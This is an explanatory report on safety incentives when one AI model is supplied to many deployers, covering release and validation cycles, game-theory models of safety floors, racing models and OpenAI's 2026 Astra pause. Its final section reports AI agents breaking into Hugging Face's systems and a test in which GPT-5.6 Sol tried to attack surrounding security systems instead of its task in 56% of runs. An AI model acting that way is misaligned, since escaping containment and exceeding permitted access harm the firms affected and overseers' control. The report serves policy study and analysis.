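# Safety incentives when one AI model serves many markets

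## How one model reaches many markets

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data and sold for many uses. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which produce text, code or commands to other software. The developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into a product or service for a particular use. One developer can supply thousands of deployers, so the same model may help a teenager with homework in a chat app, draft notes for a doctor and handle complaints for a bank.

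These markets change at different speeds. Chat apps compete with each other week by week, while a hospital or a bank may need months to approve a change of model. Yet much of what makes their products safe or unsafe is built into the model before it reaches any of them.

### From training to product

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data. This produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. At this stage, the model can continue a text fluently but doesn't respond to users in a consistent way. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples, ratings and written rules to shape how it behaves and what it refuses. Most of the work of getting the model to acknowledge when it can't answer a question, or to refuse to help with a weapon, happens during post-training, and the developer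 does it once for all its customers.

Developers of the leading closed models keep the weights, and deployers send text to the model through an interface and get text back. Open-weight models, however, can be downloaded and altered by anyone. For example, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*.

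In a consumer chat app, the model's developer usually also deploys it. The developer writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) and sets the filters that block some questions and answers. Nobody checks an answer before the user reads it.

A hospital documentation tool involves more parties. The tool records a consultation, transcribes it and has the model draft a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The deployer is often a software company that sells to hospitals. It writes the system prompt and decides which parts of the patient's record the model can read. It may also pay for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, often from one domain. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) analyse a meeting summariser, which is nearly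 the same product. They list its components as the underlying model, the fine-tuning, the sources it retrieves, the system prompt and the surrounding software. Their example of a dangerous failure is a summary of a doctor's appointment that contains invented test results. The fault could lie in several of the components, and they mention weak guardrails in a model earlier in the supply chain and training data that includes outdated textbooks or medical fiction.

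Unlike the hospital tool, the bank's customer service agent can act. It looks up an account, answers the customer and perhaps blocks a lost card. The bank decides which actions the software permits and when a member of staff takes over. Restricted lists of actions, filters and human reviewers are deployer safeguards, which are protections that the deployer puts around the model without changing the model itself.

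| What someone has to control | Consumer chat app | Hospital documentation tool | Bank customer service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and post-training | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | Developer | Deployer, if the developer offers it | Deployer, if the developer offers it |
| Filters the developer runs | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| System prompt | Developer | Deployer | Deployer |
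| Data the model reads | User | Deployer and hospital | Bank |
| Extra filters and permitted actions | Developer | Deployer | Bank |
| Human review | Usually none | Doctor signs the note | Staff take over some cases |

### What the deployer cannot see

The developer's rows are also the ones a deployer can inspect least. Beyond what the developer chooses to publish, the deployer does not know exactly which texts went into training, which examples and rules the developer used in post-training, or what changed between versions. More firms in the chain make this worse. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish providers of infrastructure, data and models from intermediaries that offer services such as fine-tuning or monitoring, and from the firms that face the user. A single hospital tool can involve all of them, often with little documentation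 of who depends on whom. Hopkins and colleagues also note that many different inputs can lead a model to the same output, so an investigator cannot trace a bad output back to one source.

The developer's filters can change which model answers a deployer's queries. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that send queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it did this because misuse in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage. Few patient notes will touch on such topics, but a deployer that had tested only Fable 5 could still pass on answers from a model it had never tested.

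Some controls have moved from the deployer to the developer. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and a cautious deployer could lower it to get steadier answers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page on the models and settings the company is withdrawing, explains that requests to Claude 4.7 and later models fail if they set temperature to anything but the default. The company recommends steering the model through the prompt instead.

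The developer can also switch a model off. According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July. Any product that depended on Fable 5 had to run on something else for those 19 days or stop working.

### Safety everywhere and safety in one domain

"Safe" means two things along this chain. General safety covers traits that matter in every use, such as honesty and refusing to help with serious harm. Domain safety covers what matters in one use. For example, a model that drafts discharge letters must not confuse micrograms with milligrams, and a bank's agent must follow credit law, which in the United States requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons they were refused.

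General safety comes mostly from post-training, so the developer supplies it and every deployer inherits it. The developer can check it with a shared evaluation, a safety test run once on the general-purpose model, whose result all deployers rely on. Domain safety depends far more on information the deployer holds, such as the patient's record, the hospital's list of approved drugs, or the file on a credit decision. Checking it requires a domain evaluation, which tests the model, or the product built on it, for that one use. If the bank's agent cannot access the decision file, even an honest model may give a rejected applicant a plausible but wrong reason.

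A product that a developer sells to a regulated sector may do little to make the model safer in that sector's work. Since July 2026, an organisation's administrator has been able to switch on a configuration of Claude for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, without going through Anthropic's staff. This helps keep patient data confidential, but the deployer and the doctor still have to check that the dose in a clinical note is right.

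The two kinds of safety overlap in practice. The invented test result that worries Sheh and Geappen is a clinical danger, but it comes from a general tendency to make unsupported claims, which a deployer can only partly correct from outside. Domain questions also come up outside the regulated products. Anthropic let Claude's paying US users connect their health and fitness data in January 2026, and in November it began letting them link their bank accounts and loans. Those users ask medical and financial questions in a chat app, where no doctor or compliance officer reads the answer first.

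### Release cycles and validation cycles

A developer's release cycle is the time between putting one model version on sale and putting out the next. The validation cycle is the time a deployer or its regulator needs to test and approve one model version for a particular use.

Anthropic launched new Claude models on twelve dates between 5 February and 9 November 2026, an average of once every 25 days. Any single deployer gets a replacement for its model less often than that, because the company sells several lines at different prices and a small, cheap Haiku does not replace a large Opus. The table therefore follows each line separately. It omits the restricted-access Mythos models.

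| Line | Launches from December 2025 to November 2026 | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 4.6 (5 Feb), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Sonnet | 4.6 (17 Feb), 5 (30 Jun), 5.5 (28 Sep) | 141, 133, 90 |
| Fable | 5 (9 Jun), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | first version, 84, 69 |
| Haiku | 5.5 (7 Oct) | 357 |

Medical devices take longer to review. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide within 90 days on a 510(k) submission, the usual route for a device that resembles one already on the market. The 90 days exclude the manufacturer's earlier testing and any time the agency spends waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. For the highest-risk devices, the period is 180 days, or longer if an outside panel has to meet. If a manufacturer had submitted a device built on Opus 4.6 on the day that model came out, the 90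 days would have ended on 6 May, after the launch of Opus 4.7. By the end of a 180-day period, in early August, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would also have been on sale. A tool that only drafts notes for a doctor to sign often falls outside the device rules, in which case the hospital and its supplier set the validation cycle themselves.

There is no comparable number of days for how long banks take to first approve a model. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked US banks to have each model validated by people independent of its builders, and to review it at least once a year. A bank that reviewed its Opus model once a year would have found five newer versions at its next review.

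A deployer can skip releases by staying on a snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) until the developer retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before a retirement. The conflict between the two cycles therefore depends more on how long the developer keeps old versions running, and which customers it has in mind when it plans the next release, than on any single launch.

### Who the customers are

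Consumers are the largest market by number of users. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's third quarter. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that the research firm Emarketer expects 36.6% of US internet users to use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% to use Gemini and only 5.4% to use Claude.

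OpenAI began 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, its chief revenue officer, Dresser, expected the two to be equal by the end of the year. Business revenue caught up months early, finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders in a meeting described in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Friar put the third-quarter split at roughly half and half. Total revenue that quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

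Anthropic earns a much larger share of its revenue from businesses. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sacra reports that 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions. The subscriptions include seats that companies buy for their staff, so consumers probably account for less than a fifth of revenue.

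Most of this money comes from a fairly small group of customers. Over the previous twelve months, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none for more than a tenth. These figures don't show the shares from hospitals, banks or armed forces, because "enterprise" covers both hospital groups and software start-ups.

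Paying customers seem to move to new models quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. A deployer that takes a year to approve a model ends up paying for one older than that, so its spending on that product is not part of the 80%. But the figure may overstate how quickly customers switch, because Anthropic is growing fast and much of its revenue comes from customers who arrived or expanded recently and would have started on a new model anyway. A bank may also run its approved customer service agent on an old snapshot while its programmers use the latest release.

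Slow customers are also less able to threaten to leave, even when their contracts allow it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or end the deal with little or no notice. But Hopkins and colleagues observe that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another, and the move costs even more if the deployer has to repeat its validation. A hospital supplier halfway through an approval usually can't switch when a rival brings out a better model, as a software company can.

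If a developer spent another month on post-training and testing before a launch, every deployer would get a safer model, including those that paid nothing towards the extra work. Chat users and programmers might spend that month trying a competitor's newer release, while a hospital still validating the previous version would hardly notice the delay. When these timetables conflict, the amount of safety work the shared model gets depends on which one the developer follows.

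## Who pays for safety in a shared model

In economics, free-riding means taking a benefit and leaving others to pay for it. With a shared model, both deployers and developers can do this. A deployer can rely on the developer's post-training, and a developer can skimp on post-training if it knows its deployers will have to make up for it.

A regulator can try to prevent this with a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that it requires of the developer, the deployer or both. Researchers disagree about whether a floor on deployers alone could leave products less safe than no rule. The opposite answers come from two models in game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Neither model uses data from real firms, so they are most useful for showing which facts about a market would matter.

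### One developer and one deployer

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) describes a game in which firms invest in both safety and performance. The first version of the paper (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a simpler game in which they invest only in safety.

A regulator begins by announcing any floors. The developer then brings the model to a safety level β₀, and the deployer, which can see β₀, raises it to a final level β₁. Each can also stay out of the market, in which case both earn nothing. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share δ of that revenue and the deployer receives the rest. Their earnings, U_G for the developer and U_D for the deployer, are:

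U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because the costs are quadratic, each further step in safety costs more than the one before. The deployer pays only for what it adds to the developer's work.

In the simplest case, c₀, c₁ and r are all 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the deployer's. If the deployer adds an amount x of safety, it pays x² and gains half of x in revenue. Its profit is highest at x = 0.25, however safe the model was when it arrived. The developer can therefore count on the deployer to add 0.25 whatever it does itself. The developer faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

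### How a floor can lower safety

Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.49 from the deployer, just below the 0.5 the product reaches without the rule, and requires nothing from the developer. If the developer invests nothing, the deployer has to supply all 0.49 itself or leave the market. Supplying it costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the deployer stays, with a profit of about 0.005. The developer also receives 0.245, has no costs and is better off than before. It therefore invests nothing, and final safety falls to 0.49.

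Laufer and colleagues say a safety rule backfires when it leaves the final product less safe than no rule would. Without the floor, such a cut would reduce the developer's earnings to 0.125, because the deployer would still add only 0.25 and the product would reach only 0.25. The floor removes that loss by requiring the deployer to make up the difference.

A loss of 0.01 is small, but other floors cause larger losses. With these numbers, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. With a floor below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as it did before. The table applies the same formulas to other floors.

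| Floor | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the deployer | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the deployer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A high safety floor on the deployer makes the product safer, but the developer takes all the profit. It invests just enough to keep the deployer from leaving. If the floor goes above 2, the developer can't make that investment at a profit, and there is no product. A floor on the developer alone can't make the product less safe, because the deployer still adds its usual 0.25 on top. The developer bears the cost of this floor, and the deployer gets most of the gain.

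Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the deployer backfires in every one-attribute game of this kind, as long as both firms receive some of the revenue. The proof uses a floor slightly below the level of safety the product would reach without rules. The developer loses almost no revenue by letting safety fall to that floor, but it saves a substantial amount because the deployer will accept a much less safe model before giving up the business.

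The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share of revenue grows. In the example, if the developer gets a tenth of revenue, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 are harmful. If it gets nine tenths, the range starts at about 0.29.

Laufer and colleagues tested whether the firms could avoid the problem by bargaining over the split, δ. They simulated 49,686 games with performance in which the firms agree on δ after they learn of the floor and before they invest. Under each of the three bargaining rules they tried, some floors still backfired, but the range of such floors was narrow and the loss of safety was modest. A wider range of floors left both firms better off.

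A safety rule for deployers is most likely to fail to improve safety when it requires roughly what the industry already does. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds a clinical notes application. A rule aimed only at that company may lead it to work harder on safety while the model's developer does less, and the notes may end up no safer.

### How floors on both firms can help them

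The last row of the table is better for everyone than the first, because safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. No other pair of investments would give the two firms higher total earnings. But the firms don't choose these investments without a rule, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work and gets only half of the extra revenue.

A promise would not be enough either. Suppose both firms agree to invest 0.5. Once the developer has done so, the deployer earns 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it keeps its word. The developer would be left with 0.125, and because it expects this, it goes back to investing 0.25. A pair of floors solves the problem because the deployer can no longer cut its contribution after the developer has invested. Economists call this a commitment device. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason firms sometimes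 ask for regulation.

The second theorem covers the general case. The developer's floor is set a small amount ε above the level it would choose without rules, and the final floor is set 2ε above the final level that would result without rules. Each firm then has to do slightly more than it would have chosen to, and both earn more. The floors of 0.5 and 1 are the case where ε is 0.25.

The 2026 version extends both theorems to firms that also invest in performance, such as skill at summarising medical notes. Much then depends on whether work on safety makes work on performance cheaper or more expensive. Let c_αβ measure this interaction, with positive values where the two get in each other's way. Let c_αα and c_ββ be the costs of performance and safety on their own, and r_α and r_β the revenue from each. Some deployer-only floor just below the unregulated safety level backfires if, for both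 firms:

c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β)

If all the other numbers are 1, c_αβ must be below 1 to meet this condition, which ensures that the firms would invest in both qualities without any rule. If they would invest nothing in safety without a rule, no floor could reduce safety further.

The theorem on floors that help both firms also requires the interaction between safety and performance to stay above the negative of that limit. When the two strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward firms for investing in both, and forcing them to invest more may not raise their earnings.

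### When one market has a rule and another does not

In the example from Laufer and colleagues that is closest to this report's subject, one developer supplies healthcare providers, law firms and financial services, which have different costs and needs. When the regulator sets the same minimum safety level for all three deployers and none for the developer, safety falls in all three domains. In the 2025 version of the example, a minimum of 1.2 for deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three domains and reduced total safety.

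Setting a safety floor for the developer alone raised safety slightly in every domain. Setting floors at both levels kept that gain and further improved safety in the least safe domain. The inputs are invented to show the mechanism, so the results are not estimates for real hospitals or banks.

The theorems cover only a single deployer, but the formula for the developer's earnings extends to several. A small calculation using it suggests that a rule for one market can do harm in another. Suppose the developer supplies a hospital software company and an independent chat app, each with the numbers used above. Without rules, the developer invests 0.5, twice as much as before, because each improvement now earns revenue from two products. Each deployer adds 0.25, so both products reach 0.75.

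The regulator then sets a safety floor of 0.9 for the hospital product only. The hospital software company must reach 0.9 however safe the shared model is, so making the model safer now earns the developer extra revenue only from the chat app. The developer therefore cuts its investment to 0.25. The hospital product's safety rises from 0.75 to 0.9, but the chat app's falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

Here a strict rule works as intended in the regulated market but makes the unregulated one a third less safe. Adding a floor of 0.5 for the developer would bring the chat app's safety back to 0.75. The result depends on how the deployers pay the developer.

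### Deployers that compete and bargain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine. The developer bears none of this directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because the agencies will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

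The developer first decides how much safety training data to collect, n. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee. The deployers then choose how much safety data of their own to add, k. Finally, they decide how much to sell.

The developer's data helps everyone but fits each deployer's task less well than the deployer's own data. In the model, n points from the developer count as n^ρ of the deployer's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 1/2, 2,500 points from the developer count as 50 of the deployer's. A deployer with k points of its own therefore has a total of k + n^ρ. Accidents become rarer as this total grows, but each extra point helps less than the last.

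A deployer goes on adding data until another point would cost more than it saves. This happens at a particular total, k_m, so the deployer adds whatever is missing:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (sbA/λ)^(1/(1+s))

The target k_m rises with the cost of accidents, b, and with A, which measures how strongly a deployer's profit reacts to its own costs. It falls with the price of a data point, λ. The exponent s describes how quickly more data reduces accidents. (It is β in the original, but β already stands for safety above.)

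Suppose k_m is 100 and ρ is 1/2. If the developer collects 2,500 points, each deployer adds 50. If it collects 10,000, the deployers add nothing. The total safety level is 100 in both cases. Until the developer provides more safety than the deployers would have provided themselves, its investment changes who provides safety but not the final level.

The developer has good reason to invest in data when it has many deployers, since one batch saves money for all of them. With ρ at 1/2 and flat subscription fees, doubling the number of deployers quadruples the amount of data the developer collects, as long as the deployers still add some of their own. With enough deployers, the developer's data can exceed the deployers' target, and they stop adding any.

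The developer may still invest too little to maximise the industry's total profit. It pays for all its data but recovers only part of what the deployers save, depending on its bargaining power. If it recovers half, again with ρ at 1/2 and subscription fees, it collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise total profit. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for more data, but they bargain separately, and only after the developer has invested. Fees per token (a token is a word or part of one) reduce the developer's investment further, because they raise the deployer's cost per sale and so leave less profit to share.

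Deployers, by contrast, may spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals, but much of its gain is a loss to others in the industry. For example, five deployers whose products are fairly similar (halfway along the model's scale from unrelated to identical, with s equal to 1) aim for about 53% more safety data than would maximise industry profit.

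This isn't necessarily wasteful. With the same numbers, they are still about 3% below the level that would maximise industry profit and customers' benefit combined. Even this wider measure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers.

Competition can also reduce safety. As the number of deployers grows, each earns less from its product and lowers its own target k_m. Total safety can therefore fall at first and rise again only once there are enough deployers for the developer's investment to become the main influence on it.

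Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find a similar split for quality. Two deployers fine-tune the same model, whose basic quality is fixed. If the developer's prices are held fixed, the deployers fine-tune less when competition on price is tougher and more when competition on quality is tougher. This result applies to safety only if customers can judge how safe a product is. Qian and colleagues note that consumers can't easily anticipate how often a product will hallucinate, or make things up.

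In Tsoy's model, safety floors don't backfire unless they are so strict that deployers stop using the AI model or the developer leaves the market. A floor on deployers at or below k_m changes nothing, since they would reach that level anyway. A higher floor raises final safety, and the developer invests at least as much as before. If the floor applies to the developer, deployers may add less of their own data, but the total doesn't fall.

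In the economic model, the common remedy of making the developer pay for some of the accidents also may not improve safety. If a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer passes the cost back to them through higher fees, and safety stays the same.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

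The form of the costs affects how a deployer responds to a less safe model. In Laufer and colleagues' game, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so any cut in the developer's safety contribution reaches the customer in full. A safety floor can require the deployer to make up for that cut, which lets the developer free-ride. Tsoy's deployers already aim for a fixed total and would make up for the cut without a floor, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to free-ride.

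But the way the developer gets paid seems to matter more. If the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, the deployer's compliance costs don't affect it unless they drive the deployer away. If the two bargain after the developer has invested, those costs reduce the profit they have to divide, so a developer that skimps on safety will get a lower fee.

Changing the payment is enough to remove backfiring from the worked example, even with quadratic costs and a single deployer. Suppose the firms agree on a flat fee after the developer has invested, set at half the deployer's expected profit. Without a floor, the developer still invests 0.25. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from each further improvement, so it adds 0.5 and the product reaches 0.75.

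With a floor of 0.74, the deployer's profit before the fee would fall from 0.5 to about 0.19 if the developer invested nothing, and the fee would fall from 0.25 to about 0.10. The developer would save 0.0625 in costs but lose about 0.15 in fees, so it keeps investing. This result does not depend on competition between deployers.

Actual contracts probably fall between the two. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from usage fees. A listed price per token isn't a share of what the hospital software company earns, and it doesn't rise when a safer model saves that company money. Free-riding therefore looks more likely where small deployers pay the listed price than where a large customer negotiates its own. A study of how developers changed their safety spending after a rule for deployers took effect would be a better guide than either model, but Laufer and colleagues say there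 are still few cases to observe.

Other industries provide comparisons, such as parcel delivery. Investigators documented fatal crashes involving firms that deliver parcels for Amazon, and described strict financial and managerial policies that put pressure on those firms. Amazon denies liability, saying the contractor is responsible. The case fits the idea that a powerful firm can leave safety costs to smaller ones. It doesn't show that safety rules for contractors backfire by leading Amazon to spend less on safety, because nobody knows how much Amazon would have spent without those rules.

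### Rivals, unequal markets and time

Both models have a single developer in their main analysis, and it is unclear how rival developers would change the results. Laufer and colleagues think competition could reduce backfiring, since deployers could choose a developer that had invested enough in safety. Developers might also specialise, with one seeking customers in cautious markets and another giving those markets up.

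In an appendix, Tsoy argues that rival developers would lower the fees but not change safety investment, because a rival only gives the deployer a better alternative to bargain with. This holds only if switching developers is difficult, as it often is for a hospital supplier mid-approval. Otherwise, price competition would eliminate the developers' profits. Neither model includes a race to release first, which Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn examine in a working paper described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

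Tsoy's main analysis assumes that deployers are identical and all sell in the same market, whereas a hospital supplier and a chat app differ in almost every way and don't compete. Another appendix lets accident costs vary between deployers, so each has its own target, but the results are easy to interpret only at two extremes.

If the developer's contribution is above every target, deployers with expensive accidents and large sales influence it most. If it is below every target, the cost of accidents does not affect the developer's decision, because the contribution only saves deployers the price of data they would otherwise have collected themselves. A hospital supplier's greater fear of accidents would then make its own product safer but leave the shared model unchanged. These results apply only to fairly minor errors, because the analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the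 penalty for having no extra safety data is small.

Both formal models leave out time. In them, the developer finishes the AI model once, the deployer adapts it once, and sales begin. Delay costs nothing, and no new version arrives while a hospital is still checking the old one. But a new Opus comes out about every two months, so a deployer that followed each release would have to repeat at least some of its safety work every time. Neither set of formulas includes the cost of that repeated work.

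## How release dates are decided

A developer that tests a new model for another week keeps selling its current one, so it loses only the extra amount customers would have spent because of the new model. Some of those customers may try a rival that has just launched. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $1.3 billion a week and OpenAI's was about $0.8 billion. If a week's delay cost each company 5% of its weekly revenue (an illustrative figure, since neither publishes one), Anthropic would lose about $65 million and OpenAI about $40 million.

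Safety work also uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers.

Most of the benefit goes to deployers and their users. The developer earns something only if customers pay more for the safer model or stay longer.

In a hypothetical case, a developer can launch now or test for another week. The extra week would cost it 100 in consumer revenue and spare hospitals harm worth 150. The developer can recover only 10% of that 150 through higher prices, so it would gain 15 and lose 100 by waiting. It therefore launches now, although waiting would be better overall by 50. It would wait only if it could recover more than two thirds of the 150.

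The developer's decision depends largely on how much of the lost 100 would go to a rival. Suppose customers would spend 90 of it with the rival that week. If the rival had to wait too, the developer would lose only 10, and the 15 from hospitals would make waiting worthwhile. If customers would spend only 80 with the rival, the developer would still lose 20 when both waited, so it would prefer to launch.

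### Racing to be first

The race argument comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could work without precautions. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. If the winner's AI causes no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is how much the teams mind losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

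Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has 0.9, the second team has 0.6, and e is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its speed would be 0.4. The second team could then choose a safety level of 0.19, reach a speed of 0.41 and win. It would rather win with a 19% chance of a safe AI than lose. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, which raises its speed to 0.6. The second team could match that speed only by taking no precautions, so the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

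In general, the winner's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

More rivals usually mean a smaller lead. If a third team with a capability of 0.8 joined the race, the leader's safety would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. When capabilities are random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and e is 1, the average chance of avoiding disaster with n teams is 1/(n + 1), or one in three with two teams and one in six with five. If teams mind losing less, the leader can be safer. With e at 0.5, the leader in the original two-team race could choose a safety level of 0.6.

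This model fits ordinary product launches only loosely. A developer that comes second this month still has customers and may come first next month, so it has less reason to cut corners than a team in a single race. But it also has less reason to be careful, because most of the harm from an AI failure in a hospital falls on patients and the hospital, whereas a disaster in the model also ruins the team that caused it.

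Customers can also punish a developer that ignores safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, where one that ignores safety may be found out and sell nothing. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, its market share rises from 50% to 60% unless it is found out. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions, the developer gains on average only if the chance of being found out is below one in six. Hospitals and banks that test a model thoroughly and publish the results could therefore influence a developer more than their spending suggests.

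Developers may be most tempted to take risks when they are behind. In the short race game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players took more risks when they were behind, and their opponents' unsafe choices also affected their own. These findings came from exploratory analyses, and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it.

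*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares companies that race with companies that coordinate. Removing the contest between them as the first step closes most of the gap in every case it reports. The calculation assumes three companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, or 25% in a milder version, so it doesn't measure how real companies behave. Still, it suggests considering the 90 that goes to a rival in the example above, as well as the benefit hospitals don't pay for.

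### Testing time at OpenAI in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. People familiar with the work said OpenAI was hurrying because of competition, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

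Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean less testing. But some problems take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Developers' safety policies also take rivals into account. In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles models with dangerous abilities. The new version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from an earlier pledge to pause in certain circumstances, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Anthropic argued that the world would be less safe if one company stopped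 while its rivals continued.

### Why OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra and then released it

In 2026, OpenAI held back two models in two months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have critical cyber abilities and pauses work on it that lacks stricter security |
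| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the critical rating and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, and announced its conclusion the next day. OpenAI paused only internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

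OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release. But OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how many days the release was delayed. The model was released 27 days after the pause was announced.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the delay and how much from earlier training.

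Security is the best-supported explanation for the pause, because OpenAI gave it as the reason and the pause came within about a day of the internal tests. The effect of public scrutiny is hard to separate from that of security concerns, since the Hugging Face break-in had just shown publicly what a poorly contained model could do. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This makes a government order unlikely, although the administration was still working out how to review models before release, and OpenAI may have taken that into account.

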